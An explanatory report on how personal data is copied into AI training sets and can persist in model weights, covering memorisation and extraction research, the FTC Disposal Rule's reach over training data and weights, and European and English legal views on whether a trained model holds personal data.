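# Protecting and disposing of personal data in AI training sets and model weights

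## Where personal data sits when a model is trained, and how it gets out

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function, and a computer trains it by adjusting its numerical settings to fit examples. When the examples are loan applications, medical notes or emails, the organisation training the model handles personal data and has duties to protect it and eventually dispose of it. In the United States, the Disposal Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, governs how businesses discard information taken from credit reports and similar reports on individuals. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long an organisation may keep personal data and gives people a right to erasure.

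To comply with its duties to protect and dispose of personal data, an organisation has to know where the data is. Training makes this hard because it produces many copies of the data, and the finished model may retain some of the training examples.

### One customer's record

A hypothetical lender trains its own language model, a program that continues or answers text, on years of customer files. One customer's file holds her name, phone number, income, credit report and several emails about a late payment.

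The original data stays in the lender's business database. Engineers export a copy, often compressed for the transfer, to the machines that will train the model. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, observes in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI* that machine learning needs large datasets copied out of their original setting and stored in many formats and places, sometimes with other companies. It tells organisations to document every movement of the data and to delete intermediate files, such as compressed copies, as soon as nobody needs them.

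The engineers then clean the export by removing duplicates, junk and perhaps names. Another program splits the cleaned text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes each token as a number. The tokenised file looks like a column of integers, but anyone with the token list can turn it back into her emails.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a language model at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and so gives a fair inventory of what training leaves on disk. The data was mostly web pages, scientific papers and code, but the same steps apply to customer files. From a pool of more than 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, the team drew a training corpus, the body of data from which the model first learns, of about 6 trillion. For web text, they discarded the documents that scored worst for quality and repeated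 the best ones up to seven times. A customer's emails might therefore stay in the pool without entering the corpus, or appear in the corpus seven times. To decide how much of each category of data to include, the team also trained many miniature models, roughly five per category, each of which someone must remember to delete.

The main run can take weeks, and machines crash, so the training program regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Checkpoints accumulate quickly. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated one stage of training for an earlier, smaller Olmo model and saved 24 checkpoints, one every 1,000 updates.

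After the main training run, the lender adapts the model to its job with a fine-tuning dataset, a smaller and often private set of examples. This dataset includes the customer's emails again, each paired with the reply a good employee sent. A lender that starts from somebody else's model skips the earlier stages, so its customers' data first enters during fine-tuning.

The lender holds some records back from training as an evaluation set, to test the model on unfamiliar cases, and stores them in an ordinary file. Training logs record the progress of the run and sometimes the identifiers of the examples in each batch. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which describes a way of deleting examples from language models, notes that keeping an identifier that encodes a person's identity may conflict with a deletion policy even after the text is deleted. Once the model is in service, its operator may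 also log customers' questions and the model's answers. Backups copy much of this data.

Deleting the customer's row from the business database therefore leaves most of her data in place. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed fourteen practitioners in the EU, who repeatedly said that deletion requests do not reliably reach every part of the pipeline. Traces remain in historical datasets, intermediate extracts and derived features, which are columns calculated from the original data, such as a count of late payments. One data scientist at a bank joked that reconstructing a dataset's full history would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but it is to be expected when data is copied so much.

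### What weights are, and why they may hold her data

*SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, follows a hospital's patient data from collection through preprocessing and treats training as one more transformation, with the weights as its output. How much of the training data remains in the weights depends on the kind of model. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple case of linear regression, whose few weights come from summary statistics and are themselves aggregate statistics. By contrast, a k-nearest-neighbours model classifies a new case by looking up the most similar old ones. As the ICO notes, such a model contains training records in raw form by design, so anyone who receives the model also receives the records. A large language model does not store records as such, but its billions of weights have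 room to retain details of individual ones.

The weights of a language model usually start as random numbers. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and shifts the weights very slightly to make that token more probable. Then it moves on to the next batch. In the stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated, this happened 23,852 times, with about two million tokens in each batch. Each weight is the sum of small shifts due to everybody's text, so none is specific to the customer.

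Most of what a model picks up in this way is common to many documents, such as grammar, the layout of an email, and the fact that late payments lead to fees. But no general pattern predicts her phone number, so the model can only get it right through an adjustment specific to that number. If the number appears once, the adjustment is slight and tends to fade as training continues. If it is in her email signature and every reply quotes the signature, the adjustments add up.

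Personal data is much easier to extract from a model when it is repeated in the training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven models trained on data that included emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred fifty times or more.

Even a carefully trained model can retain training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman showing that a model has to memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases. Overfitting, where a model fits the details of its examples too closely, makes leaks more likely, but the ICO cautions that models that aren't overfitted can still be vulnerable.

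### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model memorises when it retains particular training examples, as opposed to general patterns. The lender's model has memorised the customer's phone number if, given her name and the words "phone number", it assigns a much higher probability to her real number than to other numbers of the same form.

To show that a model has memorised a text, researchers need to show that it gives the text a higher probability than it gives comparable text it never saw. Getting the model to reproduce the text is not proof on its own. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that would make Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They succeeded, but they were equally successful with a remark that the basketball player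 Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

Extraction means recovering training examples from a model's outputs or weights. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J-6B, a freely downloadable language model, 5,000 prompts, each an email header with the "From", "To" and "Subject" fields left blank. The replies contained, on average, 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data. They also contained thousands of other strings that looked like addresses but matched nothing in those emails.

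A model can memorise a text that nobody will ever extract. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that gives each of ten tokens a 90% probability produces all ten about one time in three, and at 50% each, about one time in a thousand. Cooper and colleagues found passages from books whose probability was too high to be explained by predictable wording, but still far too low for anyone to obtain them by repeated sampling. A failed extraction attempt is therefore weak evidence that the data is absent.

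Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The ICO gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on its records to predict when patients will go home. An attacker who already knows a few facts about a patient enters them, sees that the model is unusually confident, and infers that her record was in the training set. The attacker now knows that she visited that hospital in a certain period, even though the model has output none of her record. If the training data covered only people with HIV, the attacker also learns her diagnosis. Membership inference is harder with language models, at least for a document that occurred only once in the training data.

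### Losing a file and leaking through answers

Personal data can leave the lender in two ways. The first is file theft, in which somebody obtains a stored file. For example, an intruder might copy the training corpus, an employee might take a checkpoint home, or somebody might find a backup on a discarded drive. The second is leakage through outputs, in which somebody with only ordinary access to the model asks it questions and finds training data in the answers.

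Someone who steals a data file can read it immediately unless it is encrypted, while someone who steals model weights still has to extract data from them, but can take as long as they need. Brännvall and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can run any number of queries and inspect the model itself, and that the owner cannot take back a shared file. NIST adds that knowing the weights makes more powerful attacks possible. If users can only query the model through a service, the provider controls who can query it, how often, and how much each answer reveals. The provider can also shut the service down, but users keep the answers they have already received.

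The usual protections bear on these losses very unevenly:

| Protection | Theft of a data file | Theft of the weights | Leakage through answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored files and limiting access to them | Helps while the keys are safe | Helps while the keys are safe | No effect on people entitled to query the model |
| Securely deleting files nobody needs | Helps | Helps with old checkpoints | No effect while the trained model stays in service |
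| Removing identifiers before training | Helps in part | Helps in part | Helps in part |
| Removing repeated personal details before training | Little effect | Makes extraction less likely | Makes extraction less likely |
| Training with differential privacy | No effect | Limits what the weights reveal | Limits what the answers reveal |
| Capping and monitoring queries | No effect | No effect | Helps, but an attacker can spread queries over many accounts |

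Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one person's data, can change the result of training. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise, which somewhat reduces accuracy. Because the limit applies to the weights, it still holds after a thief has copied them. It does not protect the raw files or stop anyone from copying the model. NIST describes the method as protecting the training data, not the model.

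Security checklists can blur the difference between protecting stored data and limiting what a model reveals. Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, a summary of official guidance on AI data security, lists certified storage devices and secure deletion alongside differential privacy. A lender that adopted only the storage measures would protect its files but would not change its model's answers.

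### Three answers to what a model is

How the law should treat a model's weights depends on how much detail about individuals they retain, which varies between models. Brännvall and colleagues describe some trained models as little more than summary statistics, others as close to duplicates of their training records, and the rest as somewhere in between. One view is that a model is not a record of anyone, because its weights are numbers shaped by many people's data and contain no entry that a reader could look up. A second view is that a model is personal data to the extent that someone can extract personal data from it. This is close to the position of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection regulators, whose Opinion 28/2024 accepts a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extraction is insignificant. A third view treats the model as a product of the data,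 whatever its weights contain, and holds that it should be deleted along with the data if the organisation had no right to obtain or keep that data.

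## What the FTC Disposal Rule requires and which AI data it reaches

The Disposal Rule covers only information that comes from consumer reports. A consumer report is information about a person's credit, character or way of life that a reporting agency supplies for decisions about matters such as credit, insurance or employment. The rule covers a lender's credit reports and an employer's background checks, along with the datasets that engineers make from them. It does not cover most of what AI developers train on, such as web pages and computer code, because that data does not come from consumer reports.

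Congress imposed the duty in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003, which amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the 1970 statute on consumer reports. The 2003 act directed the FTC and six other federal agencies to write consistent disposal rules to reduce identity theft and other fraud that begins with carelessly discarded records. The FTC (2004) published its rule with a statement of basis and purpose, which explains the rule clause by clause and answers the 58 comments the agency had received. The rule took effect on 1 June 2005. The eCFR's *Disposal of Consumer Report Information and Records* (2004), the government's online text of the rule, showed no amendment as of 13 July 2026, so the 2004 statement still explains the current wording.

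### Who has the duty

The disposal duty applies to any person within the FTC's jurisdiction who "maintains or otherwise possesses" consumer information for a business purpose. The FTC reads "business purpose" broadly, excluding only individuals who have obtained their own reports. Its examples of covered holders include reporting agencies, insurers, landlords and car dealers, and small firms are not exempt. The holder does not have to own the data or have ordered the report, so a contractor who labels training examples containing consumer information for a lender has the duty too.

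Several financial companies asked the FTC to exempt them from the Disposal Rule because they already had to follow its Safeguards Rule, which sets data security standards for financial institutions. The FTC refused because the two rules protect different information. The Safeguards Rule covers only customers' information. Someone whom a lender turns down because of her credit report never becomes a customer, so only the Disposal Rule protects that report. The same is true of credit reports on employees and job applicants. This matters for training because a lender building a model to assess loan applications will probably train it on rejected applications as well as accepted ones. The FTC said in 2004 that where both rules apply, a firm that meets the Disposal Rule's standard also meets the disposal obligations of the Safeguards Rule, but the Safeguards Rule now sets its own time limit for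 disposal.

Banks, credit unions and firms regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission have similar disposal duties under their own regulators' rules. In 2004 those regulators planned to add disposal requirements to their existing security rules, and the FTC described all the rules as comparable in substance.

### What counts as consumer information

The Disposal Rule defines consumer information as any record about an individual, on paper or in any other form, that is a consumer report or is derived from one. The definition includes compilations of such records but excludes information that does not identify individuals, "such as aggregate information or blind data".

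The words "derived from" matter most for AI. According to the 2004 statement, they cover anything that is copied from a report, results even partly from manipulating the information in a report, or combines such information with other data. Suppose an engineer uses an applicant's credit report to calculate what share of her income goes to debt, then combines that figure with her last three emails in a training example. The example is still consumer information, even though it looks nothing like a credit report, because part of it came from one. Converting the example to tokens should make no difference, since the conversion is reversible.

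The FTC refused companies' requests to exempt credit headers, public information and "non-sensitive" information from the rule. A credit header is the part of a credit file that gives a person's name, address and Social Security number. It is not itself a consumer report, but it generally comes from one. A court judgment copied from a credit report is consumer information, even though the original is public. The FTC said a firm may consider how sensitive the data is when choosing a disposal method, but the rule still applies. A lender cannot take a fine-tuning dataset outside the rule by deleting the credit scores and keeping the contact details.

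Data can also remain covered after the names are deleted. The 2004 statement lists phone numbers, email addresses, physical addresses, driver's licence numbers and Social Security numbers as identifiers, but leaves the list open because details that identify nobody on their own can identify someone in combination. When the FTC reviewed the rule in 2016 and 2017, it pointed out that its definition of aggregate information and blind data also excludes anything with an account number (Federal Register, *Disposal of Consumer Report Information and Records*, 2017). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wanted the rule to cover anything "linked or linkable" to a person. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus, objected that covering de-identified data would add costs without protecting anybody. The FTC left the definition unchanged, but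 said it may already include other information that can identify an individual.

In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares responsibility for the FCRA, proposed several alternative tests for when data without identifiers would still count as a consumer report under the FCRA. One test was whether somebody could link the data back to a person, and another was whether the data informed decisions about specific people. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025 (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*). A lender that has stripped the obvious identifiers from a training set must therefore judge for itself whether the remaining columns single people out.

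Some commenters in 2004 wanted the rule to cover only information that the holder knows came from a consumer report. The FTC answered that the duty applies whether or not the holder knows, and that in most cases holders will or should know what they have, since anyone who obtains a consumer report may use it only for a specific permitted purpose. That assumption is fair for a loan officer with a filing cabinet but less safe for a data scientist who inherits a table with a column called "risk band", especially given what practitioners told Wang and Groth about tracing data through old extracts. The practical answer is to label the data when it leaves the credit file and keep the label on every copy. The FTC counts telling service providers and affiliates which data is consumer information as one of the reasonable measures a firm can take.

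### What counts as disposal

Disposal means discarding or abandoning consumer information, or selling, donating or transferring a medium that stores it, such as a computer or a disk.

The Disposal Rule applies when a lender sells a server with a training file still on its disk. Under the same wording, it applies when the lender returns leased training machines, gives old laptops to a school or sends a faulty drive back to the manufacturer with such information still on them. Selling the information alone is not disposal, so the rule does not apply when a lender sells a training file to another company and sends it over a network, although the FCRA's restrictions on selling and using consumer reports still apply.

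Abandonment is less clear, because the FTC's explanation of the definition gives no test for when neglect becomes abandonment. An AI project can end without anyone deleting its datasets and checkpoints, which then sit in a storage account that no one looks at. A firm that still pays for the account and controls access to it can argue that it is storing the data, but this would be harder to argue for a firm that has lost track of the account or let it lapse.

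Under Section 682.4, the Disposal Rule does not require anyone to keep or destroy any record, and it does not alter any other law that does. The rule therefore sets no deadline for deletion, and a lender may keep its credit files and training sets for thirty years without violating it. The disposal duty applies only when an organisation discards data or parts with a disk that holds it. Any obligation to delete must come from another source, such as the Safeguards Rule or a regulator's order.

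### What "reasonable measures" means

Anyone who disposes of consumer information must take reasonable measures to prevent unauthorised access to it or use of it. The FTC accepted that few methods of destruction are foolproof and did not demand perfection. It expected firms to consider how sensitive the information is, the nature and size of their own operations, the costs and benefits of different methods, and relevant changes in technology. It also thought reasonable measures would very likely have to include staff training and policies and procedures on disposal.

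Consumers Union asked for a more specific minimum standard, and an association of records managers wanted every firm to adopt a formal written programme. The FTC kept the flexible standard, which most commenters supported. Flexibility makes the rule harder to apply with confidence, but it has let the rule apply to two decades of new storage technology without amendment. Technological change is one of the factors that determine what is reasonable, so a method of erasure that was reasonable in 2005 may not be now.

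Consumers Union also worried that the phrase "in connection with its disposal" could limit the protection to the act of disposal. The FTC answered that the phrase means both during and after disposal. A lender that wipes a drive badly and sells it is still responsible if the buyer later recovers the credit files.

The rule gives five examples of reasonable measures:

1. For paper, policies that require burning, pulverising or shredding, so that nobody can practicably read or reconstruct the information.
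2. For electronic media, policies that require destruction or erasure to the same standard.
3. For a firm that hires a disposal company, checking the company beforehand, identifying the material to it as consumer information, and signing and monitoring a contract that requires proper disposal. The checks might include reading an independent audit or asking for references.
4. For a service provider that holds the information on a client's behalf, policies against unauthorised or accidental disposal, and destruction by the methods in the first two examples.
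5. For a financial institution under the Safeguards Rule, including disposal in the security programme that the Safeguards Rule already requires.

The FTC intended these examples as illustrations, not safe harbours, and a firm can comply in other ways. Each of the first four also requires the firm to monitor whether people follow the policy or contract, so a deletion policy that engineers ignore would not meet the example. Because of the word "practicably", the aim is to defeat any realistic attempt at recovery, not every theoretically possible one.

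The FTC revised the third example after a dispute that bears on cloud computing. Shredding and records companies complained that the draft would make them liable for whatever their clients sent them, even if nobody had told them what it was or paid them to destroy it. In the revised example, the client has to tell the company what the material is. The FTC kept service providers within the rule, but said it would give strong consideration to a client's failure to give notice or to contract for disposal. It would also consider what the provider knew or should have known, and the two firms' past dealings.

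When the FTC sought comments on the rule in September 2016, an association of data destruction companies asked it to clarify whether the rule applied to cloud providers and to makers of digital copiers that might retain what they copy. The FTC replied in 2017 that it saw no need for new wording because the rule already applies to "any person" who possesses consumer information for a business purpose. Much like a shredding company, a company that rents out storage or processors for training therefore has its own duty under the rule, and its client should tell it what data it is holding.

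### Enforcement and present standing

In its first Disposal Rule case, which ended in 2007, the FTC alleged that American United Mortgage Company had left loan documents in and around an unsecured dumpster near its office. Hundreds of documents turned up there in February 2006, many in open bags, including consumer reports on 36 people. FTC staff wrote to the company in March, but more documents turned up at least twice after that. The company paid a $50,000 civil penalty and agreed to an independent security audit every two years for ten years.

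The second case was against Gregory Navone, a mortgage broker in Las Vegas. According to the FTC, he put about 40 boxes of records, including tax returns, bank statements and at least 230 credit reports, in a dumpster that anyone could reach. He paid $35,000 under an order that a federal court entered on 30 December 2009. The records came from companies he had owned, but Navone himself was the defendant. The founder of a failed AI start-up who keeps a drive of credit data might also be personally liable for disposing of it improperly.

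In 2012, the payday lender PLS Financial Services and two related companies agreed to pay $101,500, the largest of the three penalties. The Justice Department's *Company to Pay $101,500 Civil Penalty for Dumping Sensitive Consumer Documents* says police retrieved boxes of intact documents, including credit reports, from bins near four of the group's stores around Chicago. The companies also had to accept outside assessments of their security for twenty years. The maximum penalty was then $3,500 per violation, and federal agencies have since had to raise such limits with inflation.

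These cases are a poor guide to how the FTC would treat an AI developer. All three concerned only paper records, and all three ended in settlements, so no judge had to decide what "derived from" means or how thoroughly a firm must erase a disk. The cases also don't show how the FTC would set a penalty for a training set containing 100,000 credit reports, because American United paid about $1,400 for each consumer report found in February 2006, while Navone paid about $150 for each credit report in his boxes.

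The FTC kept the Disposal Rule unchanged in its 2017 review because it had seen no evidence of harmful practices that a wider rule would address. None of the 11 comments it received asked for repeal or a narrower scope. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda*, published on 14 August 2026, does not list the rule among its current rulemakings. The agenda covers only rulemakings likely to affect small businesses, but the Disposal Rule applies to small businesses, so an amendment in progress would probably be listed. The next review is due about now, because the FTC reviews each of its rules every ten years and began the last review of this one in September 2016. It would be an obvious occasion to ask about trained models, since every review invites comments on changes in technology.

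### When AI data comes from a consumer report

The Disposal Rule applies only when a consumer report is involved. The FCRA defines a consumer report as information that a consumer reporting agency communicates, that bears on something like a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation, and that is used or expected to be used to decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or something similar.

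A firm's record of its own dealings with a customer does not meet this definition. A lender's note that a borrower paid late in March is not consumer information, and neither is the borrower's email apologising for it. If the lender trains a model only on its own payment records and correspondence, the Disposal Rule does not apply when it discards the training set, although other laws may. If an engineer adds a column of credit bureau scores, the rule covers every row that identifies a borrower.

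The purpose of the data can be harder to determine than its source. Kuehn and colleagues note that courts have long asked whether the supplier of the information intended it for a purpose that the FCRA covers. Under that approach, a marketing dataset that its seller never meant for credit decisions does not become a set of consumer reports merely because the buyer trains a credit model on it. The CFPB's 2024 proposal would have made the buyer's use enough, but the proposal lapsed.

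The output of software that scores people might itself be a consumer report. In a November 2024 circular, the CFPB concluded that when an outside company assembles or evaluates information about workers for hiring decisions, the resulting scores and dossiers are generally consumer reports, whatever method produces them. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the statute did not change. A court is now considering the question.

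On 20 January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job candidates for large employers. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Microsoft, Bayer and Chevron among its customers. The applicants allege that Eightfold compiles personal data from sources such as social media, then scores each candidate's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, adds that the software allegedly labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human reads their applications. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Outten & Golden, compares these evaluations to employment background checks. If the comparison is right, applicants should have had notice of the reports and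 a chance to dispute errors, whether or not the scores are biased.

Eightfold replies that it is a software company. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that employers build its software into their own systems and use it internally to analyse information that applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

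Whether Eightfold counts as a reporting agency depends largely on where its data comes from. If the software only analyses what applicants send to an employer, Eightfold looks like a tool supplier, and the employer is doing its own assessment. If Eightfold gathers information about applicants from elsewhere and delivers an assessment of them, it looks much more like a reporting agency. The two sides disagree about where the data comes from, and Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes a statement in which Eightfold denied scraping social media.

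Eightfold can draw some support from two older sources. FTC staff advised in 1997 that a company selling software for compiling consumer report information was not itself a reporting agency, because its users did the compiling. The CFPB disputed that advice in a circular that is no longer in effect. In 2015, a federal magistrate judge in California held that LinkedIn's "Reference Searches", which showed employers people who had worked at the same company as a candidate, were not consumer reports (Mintz, 2015). That ruling may not help Eightfold much, because a list of former colleagues is much less like a background check than a score that predicts success in the job is.

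The case moved from a California state court to the federal court for the Northern District of California. Eightfold filed its last brief in support of dismissal in July. The motion was still undecided on 1 October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described the case. A ruling against Eightfold at this stage would let the claim go forward but would not necessarily decide that the scores are consumer reports.

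If a court decides that the scores are consumer reports, the Disposal Rule will apply to them. Employers that store the scores will hold consumer information, as will any developer who trains a new model on them together with applicants' names. The decision would not automatically extend the rule to the raw material behind the scores. The rule covers information derived from a consumer report, and a web page used to prepare a report is not derived from it.

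### A lender retires its model

Suppose a lender that is not a bank buys credit reports from a credit bureau and fine-tunes a language model on its credit files to draft decisions on loan applications. After a year, the lender closes the project.

| What the lender has left | Is it consumer information? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The original credit reports | Yes | They are consumer reports |
| Training examples with applicants' names | Yes | The engineers derived them from the reports |
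| Rows without names but with account numbers | Yes | An account number is a personal identifier |
| Summary statistics, such as the average credit score in each state | No, if each figure covers many people | They are aggregate information |
| Copies on a cloud vendor's machines | Yes, where the lender's own copy would be | The vendor possesses the same records |
| The model's weights | Undecided | See below |

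The lender does not have to destroy the original reports when it closes the project. It may need them for its loan business, and another law may require it to keep them. If it discards them, it must do so properly.

The training examples are more likely to cause trouble, because nobody needs them any more and several people may have copies. The lender has to properly erase each copy, including copies of rejected applications and tokenised versions, when it discards the copy or the machine that stores it.

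Replacing each account number with a random code could take the nameless rows outside the rule if the lender destroys the table that matches codes to accounts and the other columns do not identify anyone. A row with a date of birth, a postcode and the exact amount of a mortgage may well identify one borrower. Summary statistics can also reveal personal data. If only one person in a small county applied for a loan, the average credit score of the county's applicants is her credit score.

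When the lender uploaded the data, it should have chosen a vendor capable of disposing of the files properly, told the vendor that they contained consumer information, and put the disposal terms in the contract. When the project closes, the lender should check that the vendor has carried out those terms for its copies. It should not simply stop paying for the account, because it could then appear to have abandoned the files. If the lender never told the vendor that the files contained consumer information, both companies still have the duty to dispose of them properly, but the FTC would give strong consideration to that failure in judging the vendor.

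The weights are harder to classify. The rule's definition of consumer information extends to records in electronic "or other form", and fine-tuning manipulates information in consumer reports, so the weights result in part from that manipulation. But the definition also requires a record about an individual and excludes information that does not identify anyone. On one reading, the weights blend so many people's data that they are not a record about any of them. On another, they are consumer information to the extent that somebody can recover identifiable details of the reports from them. The FTC wrote the rule in 2004 with paper and disks in mind, and the 2017 review did not consider trained models.

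A lender that no longer needs the model can avoid the question by erasing the weights along with the training data. Selling a copy of the weights over a network would not be disposal on either reading, although on the second the FCRA's restrictions on selling consumer reports might apply. Selling a server with a checkpoint on its disk would be disposal on the second reading, so the lender should wipe the disk first.

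The lender might also erase the training data and keep using the model. If the model can still reproduce parts of the credit reports, a critic could argue that the lender has not disposed of them reasonably, because the duty to protect the information continues after disposal. The lender has a good reply, because under section 682.4 the rule does not require it to destroy any record. If the weights are a record of its applicants, the lender may keep them and has not yet disposed of them.

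## The view that a trained model is not a record of anyone

If a trained model is not a record of anyone, a lender can erase its credit files, keep the model it built from them, and have no further obligations to the people in those files because of the model. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Germany's Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues for this view at length. It concludes that large language models store no personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to merely keeping one. The Commissioner published the paper to stimulate debate, and it is not legally binding.

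### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The authority first distinguishes the model from the system around it. Besides the model, a chatbot has a user interface, input and output filters, and often a database or web search that adds material to the prompt. If the chatbot names a real person, the name may have come from any of these, so the answer alone does not show what the weights contain.

The authority then uses the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") as an example. A tokeniser typically splits her name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and "gelogen" into "gel" and "ogen". None of these fragments is about her, and "gel" also begins "gelb" ("yellow"). Training adds only the likelihood that one fragment follows another in a given context. If "Mü" is more likely to continue as "Müller" than as "Mühe" ("effort"), that is a fact about German rather than about a woman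 called Mia Müller.

The legal argument depends on the GDPR's definition of personal data as information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The authority reviewed items that the Court of Justice of the European Union has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each refers to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. A library card number does the same, because the library's database links it to a name. In the authority's view, tokens and the learned relationships between them do not refer to anyone in this way. It concludes that the weights contain no information relating to a person, so it sees no need to ask how easily somebody could identify a person from them. It acknowledges that the Court has not ruled on language models.

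The Hamburg authority rejects the comparison of model weights to an encrypted copy of the training text, because anyone with the key can fully reverse encryption, whereas no key turns the weights back into the complete training data. Denmark's regulator had already concluded in October 2023 that an AI model is not personal data. It compared a model to a statistical report that contains only conclusions and aggregated data, which is not personal data even though the analysts needed personal data to write it. The Hamburg authority cites this reasoning with approval.

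The argument from tokens is weak because an ordinary text file also consists of characters that are about nobody, and their order makes the file a record. Model weights can be a record too if they preserve that order for particular people. For "Mü" and "ller", they preserve only a common surname, which is harmless. But if a model gives a high probability to the right digits of a customer's phone number, it has almost certainly taken them from her records. Hamburg's stronger, factual claim is that training removes references to individuals and leaves general patterns. That is true of most of what a model learns, but not all of it.

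Not all German regulators have followed Hamburg. A&O Shearman's summary, *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, reports that in October 2024 the Baden-Württemberg authority said a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers. The authority also told providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data from a system's output. The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output. The same weights could therefore contain personal data for one user and none for another. The European Data Protection Board's later opinion also conflicts with Hamburg's position, because it makes a model's anonymity depend on how likely it is that personal data can be extracted.

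### What Hamburg still regulates

The authority's conclusion covers only the stored model. A developer that trains on personal data still needs a legal basis for doing so and must respect people's rights over the training data. Both requirements also apply to companies that fine-tune someone else's model. The authority advises these companies to use as little personal data as possible and to prefer synthetic data where it is good enough.

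Data protection law still applies to prompts and answers. Suppose someone types her name into a company's chatbot and gets a false statement about herself. According to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, she can demand access to the personal data in the input and output, and can have it corrected or, where the law allows, erased. She cannot demand a change to the weights. This remedy is fairly weak, because correcting one answer does not stop the chatbot from repeating the false statement, and the company would have to add a filter to prevent that. The authority may not want to go further because, by its description, the weights are not fully interpretable and nobody can adjust specific ones without putting the whole model at risk.

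The conclusion matters most to companies that use models built by others. If a developer had no right to train on certain personal data, the authority holds only the developer responsible. Another company can later deploy the model lawfully if its own inputs and outputs comply.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

An English court has reasoned in a similar way about copyright. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court of Justice, 2025), the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Getty said that Stability had trained the model on millions of its photographs without permission. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its copyright claim about the images the model generated because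 Stability had blocked the prompts in question.

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the model. English law forbids anyone from importing or distributing an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy" of a work. An article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article because making them had involved copying its photographs.

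In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so a file in cloud storage can be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. Both sides relied on a 2004 case in which the court treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. Getty took this to mean that an article need not retain the work. The judge replied that the chip had once contained the work, whereas the weights never had. Exposure to the photographs altered the weights, but in her words they were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

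Getty did not contend that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs, and both sides accepted that the model's weights did not hold the photographs' visual information. The judge therefore did not have to weigh evidence of memorisation, so the ruling does not settle a case in which a claimant can show that a model retained particular works.

Most of Getty's trade mark claim failed, but the judge did find some infringement in the model's outputs. Some versions of Stable Diffusion produced images with Getty's watermarks, which she observed could not have happened unless the training data had included watermarked images. Generating images with a model could thus break the law even though the model contained no copy of any photograph. Hamburg similarly regulates a model's answers but not its weights.

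Copyright is only a partial analogy for personal data, because it protects the way a work expresses something, while data protection law covers information about people in any wording. If a model outputs, in new words, the fact that a particular borrower defaulted in March, it discloses personal data about her even if it copies no protected text. A finding that a model contains no copies would therefore not show that it contains no personal data. The distinction between a product and the materials used to make it does apply in both cases.

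Even the copyright point is still open, because on 16 December 2025 the same judge let Getty appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025). She said that no court had considered the issue before and that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. The law firm Burges Salmon, in its note *Getty Images v Stability AI*, expects the appeal to depend on whether a model has to store an actual copy to be an infringing copy. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a model could be unlawful because of how it was made, whatever its weights contain.

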